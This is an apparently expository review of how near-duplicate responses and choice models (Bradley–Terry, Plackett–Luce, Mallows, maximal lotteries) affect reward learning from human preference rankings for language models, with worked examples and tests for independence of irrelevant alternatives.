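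The simulated population has the same structure as the one in the proof. Forty per cent of annotators really like romance, are mildly interested in art and have no interest in food. Another 30 per cent rank food first, romance second and art last, and the remaining 30 per cent rank art first, food second and romance last.

The researchers made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. In the second, they added "restaurants" to the list of topics but kept the annotators the same. Descriptions of restaurants are near-duplicates of descriptions of food, so about half of the responses in this dataset were about eating, up from a third. The reward models were neural networks that took an embedding of each description as input.

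With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest in the dataset with restaurants. The proof predicts this change, since art usually beats food in this population and romance usually loses to it. With the weighted fit, each topic's average reward stayed roughly the same.

The theorem assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, but in the study each description appeared in only one comparison, as is common in real preference data. The networks therefore had to learn from the embeddings that different descriptions of food are alike. The standard fit still showed the predicted sensitivity.

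The weighted fit requires choosing a space, and the main results use a cube in the high-dimensional embedding space. Most points in the cube probably don't correspond to any text, so it is unclear what the weights measure. Other spaces gave similar results, which suggests that the choice did not matter much for this prompt.

Procaccia and colleagues say that their study does not show how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice. They designed the experiment so that answers to "Describe Paris" divided sharply into categories, whereas ordinary answers might cover several topics. They also chose the annotators' preferences, which influence the effect. They acknowledge that the theorem requires many comparisons of each pair, which may be unrealistic, and suggest grouping similar responses into clusters so that each cluster has more data. Some clusters could still be near-duplicates of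 one another, and the result might depend on how developers form the clusters.

The conference version of *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* mentions independent work by Berriaud and Wattenhofer, also from 2025, that addresses the same problem with different weights. Nobody seems to have tested either approach on a large set of human preferences.

### Using the policy's probability as the score

Some training methods are far more sensitive to duplicates because they score a response by the probability that the policy produces it. Xu and colleagues analyse one of these methods, inclusive learning, which is meant to produce a policy that reflects the range of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, the policy should produce the first kind 60% of the time.

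Inclusive learning uses the logit loss with $r(y) = \log \pi(y)$, plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a pair, the predicted probability that annotators choose $y_1$ is therefore

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_1)+\pi(y_2)}.$$

Suppose the category that 60% of people prefer contains 10 equivalent messages and the other contains $m$. Let $q$ be the total probability of the first category, spread evenly over its messages. To match the 60% share in pairs, each message in the first category has to be 1.5 times as probable as each message in the second:

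$$\frac{q/10}{(1-q)/m} = \frac{3}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{15}{15+m}.$$

| Messages in the less popular category | Probability of the more popular category |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% |

The policy reflects people's preferences only when the two categories are the same size. With 1,000 messages in the less popular category, it almost never produces what most people want, even though it predicts every pairwise choice correctly.

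This is the red bus problem on a much larger scale. The pairs give the messages values in the ratio 3 to 2, but a policy has to divide its probability among all possible messages at once. Using the values from the pairs to do this amounts to predicting, with the logit formula, how people would choose from a set of $10 + m$ messages. People in this example would still choose the first category 60% of the time, whatever the value of $m$.

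DPO avoids this error because it divides the policy's probability by the reference model's. Suppose the reference model produces each category half the time. If the second category has more messages, each has a lower probability under the reference model too, so $m$ cancels. With $\beta = 1$, DPO gives the first category a probability of 60% for any $m$.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has the same weakness as inclusive learning. For each pair, it charges a loss of

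$$\max\left(0,\; \delta + \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi(y_c)}\right),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen message, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\delta$ a fixed margin. It also penalizes distance from the base model. With enough data, and 60% of annotators on one side, the average loss is lowest when each message they prefer is $e^{\delta}$ times as probable as each of the others. For a margin of 1, that gives the popular category a probability of about $27/(27+m)$, or 21% with 100 messages in the other category and 2.6% with 1,000. A larger margin delays the problem, but the probability still approaches zero as $m$ grows.

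Xu and colleagues predict that both methods will favour long answers. In their example, 60% of people prefer an idea that takes about ten words to express, and 40% prefer one that takes about a thousand. The longer idea has many more equivalent wordings. If three words in the short answer and 300 in the long one each have one synonym, the short answer has 8 wordings and the long one has $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. The formula then gives the short idea almost no probability.

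This extreme figure assumes that the policy gives every wording of an idea the same probability, which real language models do not. The penalty for diverging from the base model would also limit the effect on smaller datasets. Xu and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the popular category becomes less likely as the other category grows, but they did not test the prediction about length on real text.

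### Maximal lotteries

With weighting, each response still gets a single reward. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes to train the policy on pairwise preferences directly, without a reward model. A lottery here is a probability distribution over responses, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery can beat on average. If one response comes from the maximal lottery $p$ and the other from any lottery $q$, then

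$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,\big[P(y \text{ over } z)-P(z \text{ over } y)\big] \ge 0.$$

This is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a response, and the player whose response more people prefer wins an amount equal to the size of the majority.

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, and the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. In the example with A, B and C, A is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always produces A, however many duplicates of B or C are in the pool.

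The cyclic example in Procaccia and colleagues' proof has no Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery gives about 42% to $a$, 15% to $b$ and 42% to $c$. If $c$ has an exact duplicate, the two share the 42% and the other probabilities stay the same. But if 50.1% of people prefer a slightly reworded version of A to A itself, and the new version does just as well against B and C, all of A's probability moves to the new version. The method is not robust in Procaccia and colleagues' sense, but this particular change would hardly matter to users.

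Developers cannot list all possible responses to a prompt, so they have to approximate the equilibrium. A family of methods called Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy against an opponent, often an earlier version of itself, to do this. *Jackpot!* proves that the equilibrium of this training is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses choose at random.

For the experiment on adding a third option, the researchers asked the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to name its favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from a population in which 60% prefer blue to red and 40% prefer red. They trained one copy of the model with a Bradley–Terry reward model and PPO, and another with self-play preference optimization, a method from the Nash learning family. With only red and blue available, both copies almost always answered "blue".

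The researchers then added green. The 60% ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the other 40% ranked them red, green, blue, so nobody changed their mind about red and blue. The policy trained with PPO now almost always answered "red", while the other policy still answered "blue".

Average win rates explain the difference. Red beats green every time, while blue beats green only 60% of the time, so red's average win rate is 70% and blue's is 60%. Red gets the higher reward whenever green makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Green is not a duplicate of either colour, so weighting by similarity might not have helped.

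In another test, the simulated preferences formed a perfectly balanced cycle. The self-play policy produced each colour about a third of the time, while the PPO policy settled on green, although green was no more popular than the others.

In these small tests, which used one-word answers and known preferences, both algorithms behaved as the theory predicts. The tests don't show how well self-play approximates a maximal lottery over long texts. The researchers also question whether comparing sentences reveals what people really prefer, and note that a good response in one setting may be inappropriate in another.

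There is also a theoretical argument for maximal lotteries. Suppose each annotator's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ measures how strongly those rewards determine the annotator's choices. A policy can be judged by the ratio of the best possible policy's average reward to its own. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, when $\eta$ is large, this ratio can reach at least about $\eta$ for a policy that maximizes the fitted Bradley–Terry reward, but is at most about $\eta/2$ for a maximal lottery. No method that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a lower ratio.

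A drawback of maximal lotteries is that they can give little or no weight to a large minority's preferences. In the colour experiment, 40% of the population preferred red to blue, but the policy almost never produced red.

### When standard training satisfies voting criteria

The standard fit can rank a Condorcet winner below another response, yet it works well in practice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains this by noting that developers usually pay for only one judgment of each pair. The paper proves that if exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the highest reward to any response that wins all its comparisons. If the labels form a complete ranking without cycles, the fit reproduces that ranking.

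The result follows from average win rates. With one label per pair, each win rate is 0 or 1, so a response's average depends only on how many opponents it beat. A narrow win therefore counts as much as a clear one, and B can no longer make up for losing to A by beating C more convincingly.

But the theorem concerns the labels in the dataset, which may not match what most people prefer. Suppose three randomly chosen annotators each judge a different pair from the example with A, B and C. The probability of winning both comparisons is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 for A, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for B, and 0.09 for C. In the other 26% of cases the labels form a cycle, and all three responses get the same reward. The fit therefore always satisfies the criterion, but it ranks A, the population's Condorcet winner, first only about a third of the time.

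It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to a network trained on many prompts. Such a network may effectively average the labels of thousands of similar comparisons. The win rates would then be fractions again, and the strength of a response's wins would matter as before.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", since it results from the cost of collecting labels. For datasets with several judgments per pair, they propose replacing each pair's judgments with a single label for the majority's choice. The fit then orders responses by how many opponents they beat by majority vote, which is the Copeland voting rule. This rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, so A ranks first with or without a duplicate of B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many developers already reduce their labels to majority votes before fitting.

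A drawback of this improvement is that a majority of 51% then counts as much as one of 99%. Duplicates can also still change the ranking when there is no Condorcet winner. In Procaccia and colleagues' cyclic example, each response beats one other, so all three tie. Duplicating $c$ gives $b$ two victories and moves it to the top.

Xiao and colleagues also question whether a policy should always produce the majority's favourite. They suggest that if 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the policy should produce it 60% of the time. They extend this to larger pools with a criterion called preference matching, under which the policy should adopt a distribution whose probability ratios match the odds in every pair, if one exists. Such a distribution exists exactly when a Bradley–Terry model fits the pairs.

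Near-duplicates also cause problems for preference matching. If half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, any two of the answers "dog", "cat" and "feline" split the vote evenly. Preference matching then requires a probability of 1/3 for each answer, so the policy would answer "dog" only a third of the time. Inclusive learning has the same problem when it treats each wording as a separate option.

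## Rankings of several sampled completions

Developers usually sample the responses to a prompt from one or a few language models, so the extent to which duplicates distort rewards depends on how much these samples repeat one another.

### How alike the samples are

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, sampled ten responses to each of 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, such as a request for a riddle. They counted two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. To apply this rule, they trained a classifier on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of another 100 pairs. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers in ten tries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. If ten samples contain only three distinct answers, any four of the samples include at least two that are equivalent.

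Smaller models repeated themselves less. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 distinct answers, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 3.20. All 20 models date from 2024 or early 2025. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers varied more than most of the models' did, even though they were colleagues.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They converted the responses to embeddings and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were only slightly less similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same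 similarity among repeated responses for all 38 models it covers.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues give a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2, but it comes from responses to unrelated prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same question will be much more similar than that. In the original data, they found that responses answering the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction.

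Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and had a language model label what each response compared time to. Of the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. Suppose a developer draws four of these responses at random for an annotator to rank. There is a 52% chance that all four use a river and a 37% chance that exactly three do. About three quarters of the sets with any variety therefore contain three similar responses and one different one, as in the Oppenheimer experiment. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics in the study, so responses to most prompts should vary more.

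None of these studies measured whether annotators value similar responses equally, as they must for the responses to count as near-duplicates. An annotator may find one river metaphor beautiful and another trite.

Repetition among sampled responses can also remove all information from the data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. They had a GPT-4o judge pick the response closer to a given set of values, such as traditional or secular ones, and trained Llama models on its choices. When the responses were independent samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, as expected by chance. Using responses from 21 different models instead of one barely helped. When a single model wrote four deliberately different responses together, the win rates rose to around 70–90%.

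Instructions can therefore reduce near-duplicates more than adding models does. In the same study, raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, did not reliably widen the range of values. In *NoveltyBench*, keeping earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one made three leading models' answers roughly as diverse as people's. Requesting unique answers in the system prompt made little difference.

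### How developers collect and use rankings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the best-known early example of training on rankings. About 40 contractors produced the project's human data. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers had annotators rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers trained the reward model on all of these pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

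At first, the researchers mixed the pairs from all prompts into one dataset and shuffled them. The reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several pairs and so contributed to several separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. This also saved computation, since the network had to process each of nine responses only once, instead of once for every pair it appeared in. According to Lambert, developers still typically group pairs this way, which also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss.

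Grouping deals with overfitting, but it doesn't show how informative a ranking of similar responses is. Most InstructGPT comparisons were between outputs of the supervised policies, which the researchers had trained on human demonstrations. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier noted that pairs of similar outputs from one policy played a large role in their training, and that such pairs have no clear right answer. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

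Later public datasets differ in who wrote the responses and who judged them. In OpenAssistant, volunteers wrote most of the replies and also ranked them. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored four responses to each, all from different language models. In Nectar, GPT-4 ranked seven responses per prompt, and the Starling reward models learned from these rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss. GPT-4's rankings still include comparisons between near-duplicates, but they don't combine the judgments of people with different tastes.

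PRISM's 1,500 participants produced about 27,000 comparisons. In the first turn of a conversation, the responses came from several of 21 models. In later turns, they were all samples from the model whose first response the participant had preferred, so near-duplicates are more likely. Only one person judged each prompt, so it is impossible to see how opinions divide over the same set of responses. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for 2,582 of its prompts, but it records a single choice instead of a ranking.

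Developers can turn one ranking into training data in several ways, and with near-duplicates in the set, these can lead to very different rewards.

### Four fits to the same rankings

Suppose annotators rank one concise answer and three informative ones. The concise answer comes last for 70% of annotators and first for the other 30%. Annotators have no preference among the informative answers, so they order those three at random. In a direct comparison, the concise answer would beat any one of the informative answers 30% of the time.

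If the developer keeps only the winners, the logit model implies that the concise answer would win 56% of pairs, as in the Oppenheimer experiment. Pairing each winner with the three losers gives the same 56%.

Using all six pairs from every ranking gives the right answer. Three of the pairs compare the concise answer with an informative one. The concise answer wins all three in 30% of the rankings and loses all three in the other 70%, so it wins 30% of these comparisons overall. Each informative answer beats each of the others half the time, and the Bradley–Terry model fits all of these win rates exactly.

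The Plackett–Luce model treats each ranking as a series of choices. Let the exponential of the reward be 1 for each informative answer and $v$ for the concise one. The concise answer is available for the first choice in every ranking, where it competes with three others. In the 70% of rankings where it comes last, it's also available for a second choice, against two others, and a third choice, against one. The best-fitting $v$ makes the expected number of times it is chosen equal to the actual number, which is 0.3 per ranking:

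$$\frac{v}{v+3} + 0.7\,\frac{v}{v+2} + 0.7\,\frac{v}{v+1} = 0.3.$$

The solution is $v \approx 0.255$, so the model predicts that the concise answer would win $0.255/1.255$, or about 20%, of pairs.

| Use of the rankings | Concise answer's predicted share against one informative answer | Reward of an informative answer minus reward of the concise one | Share of annotators who must want informative answers for these to get the higher reward |
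|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only, logit | 56% | −0.25 | 75% |
| Winner paired with each loser | 56% | −0.25 | 75% |
| All pairs | 30% | 0.85 | 50% |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce | 20% | 1.37 | 41% |

The Plackett–Luce fit gets the order right here but exaggerates the gap. An annotator who dislikes short answers makes one judgment, but the model counts it as three separate rejections of the concise answer. The last column of the table shows that this can also reverse the order. If 55% of annotators wanted the concise answer, the model would still give it the lower reward. Near-duplicates thus get lower rewards when the data contain only winners, because they split the vote, and higher rewards when the model is fit to full rankings.

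The result also depends on how many places the annotators fill in. If they record only their top two, the third term of the equation disappears, and the concise answer's predicted share is 35%. This is close to the true 30% only because the two errors happen to nearly cancel.

Unlike the fit to winners, the Plackett–Luce fit clearly does not match the data it was fitted to. It predicts that the concise answer comes first in 8% of rankings and second or third in 27%, but the concise answer actually comes first in 30% and never comes second or third.

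Using all pairs gives the right share because any ranking by utility puts $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher utility. This is true regardless of how the utilities of different responses are correlated, so the shares don't depend on IIA. However, annotators must rank two responses the same way whatever else is in the set, and an attraction effect would violate that. Using all pairs also doesn't solve the problem of duplicates in the pool, since the fitted rewards still follow average win rates.

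### If the Plackett–Luce model is correct

The case for fitting the whole ranking depends on the Plackett–Luce model describing how annotators rank completions. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compare fitting the whole ranking with the InstructGPT method of using all pairs. They assume that rewards are linear in known features of the prompt and response, as if developers trained only the last layer of the network. Under this assumption and the Plackett–Luce model, both methods recover the true rewards as the number of rankings grows.

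If each response has its own alarm clock and annotators rank responses in the order the clocks ring, $a$ ranks above $b$ whenever $a$'s clock rings before $b$'s. With rates $v(a)$ and $v(b)$, this has probability $v(a)/(v(a)+v(b))$, whatever the other clocks do, so each pair in the ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model.

The whole-ranking method is more efficient because it accounts for how the pairs within a ranking depend on one another. Zhu and colleagues prove that its estimates have a smaller variance in large samples. They don't say how much smaller in typical cases, but when all the responses are equally good, their formulas give the all-pairs estimates a variance about 6% larger with four responses and 14% larger with nine. A developer could make up for this by collecting 6% or 14% more rankings, but more data would not correct the 20% in the example to 30%.

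For a finite number of rankings, their guarantee for the whole-ranking method is the weaker one, and it gets worse as the number of responses grows. They suspect this comes from a loose proof.

The Plackett–Luce model can also lead developers to overestimate how much they learn from a ranking. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows that under this model, one ranking of $K$ items can provide $K/2$ independent comparisons of A and B if the set contains $K/2$ copies of each. The paper notes that this benefit may be an artifact of the model, since a person is unlikely to rank the copies independently. Near-duplicates raise the same problem. If 100 annotators rank the concise and informative answers, the data contain 300 comparisons between the two kinds. Treating these as independent gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for the concise answer's share, but the actual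 standard error is 4.6 points because each annotator supplies only one opinion.

Splitting rankings into pairs, which statisticians call rank-breaking, is harder when annotators leave part of the ranking blank. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) reports that taking every available pair from these partial rankings and weighting them equally can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. According to the paper, Hossein Azari Soufiani, David Parkes and Lirong Xia worked out which ways of splitting are consistent, meaning that they recover the true values as the data grow.

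Under the Plackett–Luce model, pairing each chosen response with every response still available when the annotator chose it is safe. In the earlier example with values of 6, 3 and 1, annotators choose A first 60% of the time and B 30%. Pairing each winner with the losers gives A two wins over B for every loss, which matches their true odds of 6 to 3. But if annotators mark only the worst response, no consistent set of pairs exists, because nothing ranks below the response they marked.

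Keeping only the best and worst responses of a full ranking is also inconsistent. In the same example, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 45% and C, B, A about 3.3%. A therefore wins 93% of the pairs in which A and C are the best and worst, compared with 86% in direct comparisons. Against B, it wins 78% instead of 67%. Two closely matched responses are less likely to be the best and worst, so this method leaves out many of the cases in which the weaker response wins. The estimated rewards stay in the same order, but the gaps between them are too large. During training, this has a similar effect to weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

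With one concise and three informative answers, using the best and worst responses gives exactly the right share, because the concise answer is always first or last and comes first 30% of the time. Consistency under the Plackett–Luce model therefore doesn't show how well a method handles near-duplicates. Pairing winners with losers is consistent but reverses the order here, while using the best and worst responses gets both the order and the gap right despite being inconsistent.

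### Ranked choice preference optimization

Tang and Feng's ranked choice preference optimization trains the policy on rankings without splitting them into pairs or fitting a separate reward model. It works with any choice model whose probabilities depend only on the rewards of the responses in the set. As in DPO, it replaces each reward with the scaled log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, then maximizes the probability of the recorded choices.

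With a logit model, this gives the Plackett–Luce version of DPO, cut off after however many places the annotator filled in. Their other version uses a Mallows model, which assumes that there is one central ranking and that rankings further from it are less likely. For most definitions of distance, the choice probabilities are hard to compute. The definition that Tang and Feng use gives a simple formula:

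$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(y,S)}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{\,|S|-1}}.$$

Here $d(y,S)$ is the number of responses in $S$ that rank above $y$ in the central ranking, $|S|$ is the size of $S$, and $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. A low $\phi$ means people mostly agree. If $\phi$ is 1/2 and the central ranking is A, B, C, the probabilities of choosing A, B and C are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. These probabilities depend only on the order of the responses, so a slightly better response beats its rival as often as a much better one would.

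This model violates IIA. When A and B are the only options, the odds of A over B are two to one. Adding C leaves those odds unchanged if C ranks below both, but raises them to four to one if C ranks between them. The effect depends on C's rank, whether or not C resembles either response. A near-duplicate of B would double the odds of A over B if it ranked just above B, and would leave them unchanged if it ranked just below.

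The Mallows model therefore doesn't fix vote splitting. Suppose a developer fits it to the winners from the example with one concise and three informative answers. The best central ranking puts the fewest responses above the chosen one on average. This average is 1.4 if the concise answer is first and 1.6 if it is last. The Mallows model thus also ranks the concise answer first, although most annotators prefer an informative one.

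In practice, Tang and Feng change the model in two ways. They estimate $\phi$ for each prompt from the language model's uncertainty about the next token. They also smooth the sudden jump in the loss that occurs when two responses change places, because training needs a gradient, and this makes the size of the reward gaps matter again to some extent. The largest updates come from pairs of responses with nearly equal rewards, while DPO makes its largest updates when the policy's order is badly wrong.

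In the experiments, an open reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The table gives win rates in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| DPO, best and worst of five | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
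| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 |
| Logit, best of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| Logit, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, best and worst of five | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, best of five | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |

Training the Mallows version on the top two responses gave the best results in all three columns, except that SimPO, an existing pairwise method, had a higher length-corrected score of 44.2. The Mallows version's lead over DPO falls from 12.8 points to 0.7 after the correction for length. Ranking more than the top two responses did not consistently help, and Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses may be noisy. Sets of three responses did nearly as well as sets of five.

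Results for other models were mixed. With Mistral-7B, the Mallows version trained on the top two beat DPO by about 18 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by about 6 after the correction for length, but the two were nearly tied on Arena-Hard. With Gemma-2-9B, the same version led DPO by about 4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed by about 2 after the correction for length, and it led by about 1 point on Arena-Hard. Results also depended on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged the Llama models on Arena-Hard, DPO scored 25.9, the Mallows version trained on the top two 25.8 and the logit version 24.9.

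Using all pairs, which works best in the example with the concise answer, had the worst results of any training method in the table. Each prompt supplies seven pairs, four won by the top response and three by the second, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. The InstructGPT researchers' experience suggests that the cause may be overfitting, which seven overlapping pairs from one prompt can produce unless the developer groups them. The paper does not mention grouping. If overfitting is the cause, the low score is weak evidence about whether pairs describe preferences well.

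### Whether benchmark scores say anything about IIA

The Mallows model's good results are more likely due to more rejected responses per prompt and a different distribution of updates than to dropping IIA. The logit version, which assumes IIA, also beats DPO on Arena-Hard and on the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 score. The Mallows version beats DPO on both even when the two methods train on the same best-and-worst pairs, where IIA imposes no constraint.

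The training data could not have revealed a violation of IIA, because a single reward model with fixed scores ranked all the responses. A logit model can approximate such rankings arbitrarily closely if the gaps between its rewards are large enough.

Even with human rankings, a higher benchmark score would be weak evidence about IIA. A wrong choice model can still produce a good policy, for instance if its errors only exaggerate reward gaps, as in the Plackett–Luce fit above, and poor optimization can produce a bad policy even when the choice model is correct. Testing IIA also requires choices between the same two responses in different sets. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard contain no such choices, because both compare one response from the trained policy with one from a fixed baseline model.

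## Testing for violations

The most direct test of IIA compares how people choose between two responses, A and B, with and without a third response, C. The experimenter randomly assigns half of the annotators to the pair and the other half to the set of three. If IIA holds, the odds of choosing A over B are the same in both groups. Random assignment matters because, in data such as clicks on search results, people who see different options may also differ in other ways. The same language model can judge both sets because it keeps no memory between calls.

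### Measuring a shift in the odds

Researchers usually report the change in the log-odds,

$$\Delta L = \ln\frac{P(A \mid \{A,B,C\})}{P(B \mid \{A,B,C\})} - \ln\frac{P(A \mid \{A,B\})}{P(B \mid \{A,B\})},$$

which is zero under IIA. The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. A shift of 0.69 nats doubles the odds, since $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and a shift of 0.1 nats raises them by about 10.5%. Reward gaps in a logit model have the same unit, so a shift of 0.1 nats means that the two sets imply reward gaps that differ by 0.1.

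Small shifts take many choices to detect. If $n_A$ people pick A and $n_B$ pick B, the variance of the estimated log-odds is about $1/n_A + 1/n_B$. Suppose A and B are equally popular and C takes a fifth of the choices. An 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 nats at the 5% significance level then requires about 7,000 choices from each of the sets {A, B} and {A, B, C}. If C is instead a copy of B that doubles the odds of A over B, about 160 from each set are enough. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) report in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that Luce made a rough calculation of this kind and arrived at thousands of choices.

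Position can distort the comparison, especially when language models do the judging. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 judgments from four families of open models. Swapping the order of two responses changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Chance alone cannot explain this, because a judge that ignored position and picked response A with probability $p$ each time would contradict itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than half. Experimenters therefore show each pair in both orders and, if their budget allows, each set of three in all six orders.

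Combining judgments from different presentation orders also requires care. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed over a million judgments and separated the effects of prompt wording, position and repeated calls. In one comparison, changing only the rule for ties shifted the estimated effect of a lower sampling temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

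Even with balanced positions, two runs of the same set can give different results, and this noise makes the average size of a shift look larger than it is. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, correct for it by running every set twice. Let $n_2$ be the difference in log-odds between the two runs of the pair, and $n_3$ the difference between the two runs of the set of three. They compute

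$$(\Delta L)^2 - \frac{n_2^2 + n_3^2}{2}.$$

If each run has independent noise with variance $s^2$, the difference between two runs has variance $2s^2$, so half its square estimates the noise variance in one run. Subtracting both estimates from the square of the observed shift leaves, on average, the square of the systematic shift. Without the correction, noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 in each run would look like a shift of about 0.16 nats even if IIA held exactly.

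Careless answers can also look like a violation. Suppose a judge prefers A to B at odds of four to one but picks a position at random 10% of the time. When only A and B are offered, A gets 77% of the choices and B gets 23%. Adding an option C that is so bad the judge only picks it by accident changes these shares to 75.3% and 21.3%. The log odds of A over B rise by about 0.05 nats, although the judge's opinion of A and B has not changed. Comparing two sets of the same size removes most of this error.

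### The clone test

A test in which C is a copy of B can distinguish Luce's axiom from elimination by aspects, in which people discard options that lack a randomly chosen aspect. Luce's axiom predicts that adding C won't change the odds of A over B. Since C is as popular as B, the odds of A against B and C together fall by half. Elimination by aspects predicts that the odds of A over B double, while the odds of A against B and C together stay the same.

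With text, the copy of B is usually a paraphrase, which people may like less than the original. Luce's model predicts that the ratio of A choices to B choices stays the same however popular the added option is. Elimination by aspects predicts that the ratio rises, but by less if the paraphrase is less popular or shares only some of B's aspects.

### Refitting the model without one option

Econometricians often have data on choices people have already made, so they cannot change which options were offered. They can still test IIA by deleting one option, C, from every choice set, discarding the people who picked it and refitting the logit model. If IIA holds, the odds of picking A over B among the remaining people should be the same as if C had never been offered, so the coefficients should change only by sampling error.

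Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden turned this into a formal test in 1984. Let $\hat\beta_F$ be the coefficients from the full data, $\hat\beta_R$ those from the reduced data, and $\hat V_F$ and $\hat V_R$ their estimated covariance matrices. The statistic is

$$(\hat\beta_R - \hat\beta_F)^\top (\hat V_R - \hat V_F)^{-1} (\hat\beta_R - \hat\beta_F),$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples if IIA is true. A large value is evidence against IIA. In small samples the estimated difference between the covariance matrices can misbehave so badly that the statistic comes out negative.

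A 1977 test compared how well the two sets of coefficients fit the reduced data, but it was biased because both sets were estimated from the same choices. In 1985, Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao proposed a version that removes this bias by splitting the data at random and combining estimates from the two halves. Its result can depend on how the data are split.

Both tests can miss serious violations because they remove C only from the analysis, after people have made their choices with C on the screen. In the earlier example, every set contains one concise and three informative answers, and 70% of annotators want an informative one. The logit fit puts the concise answer ahead by 0.25. If two of the informative answers are deleted from each set, along with the people who picked them, the remaining shares are 0.3 and 0.233, and the concise answer is still ahead by 0.25. The tests would detect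 no violation, although most annotators prefer the informative answer in a direct comparison.

The problem is detectable when choice sets vary. Suppose half of the sets instead contain three concise answers and one informative one. The full fit then puts informative answers ahead by 1.10, while a fit to one randomly chosen answer of each kind from each set puts them ahead by only 0.85. With enough data, the tests would detect this difference.

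Seshadri and Ugander also review simulations of how these tests perform. Tim Fry and Mark Harris found that false alarm rates were often far from the intended level, and that practical datasets were much too small for the large-sample theory to apply. Simon Cheng and J. Scott Long later found that the tests often reject IIA when it is true, even with very large datasets, and often fail to reject it when it is false. Many researchers now advise against using them.

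### How much data a general test needs

These problems might seem to call for a better test, but Seshadri and Ugander prove that any test that can detect every kind of violation needs a great deal of data. They measure a violation by its distance $\delta$ from IIA, which is the largest gap between the true probability of any event in the data and its probability under the closest logit model. If the data can include every choice set that can be formed from $n$ options, the number of choices a reliable test needs grows at least as fast as

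$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\;2^{n/2}}{(\log n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2}.$$

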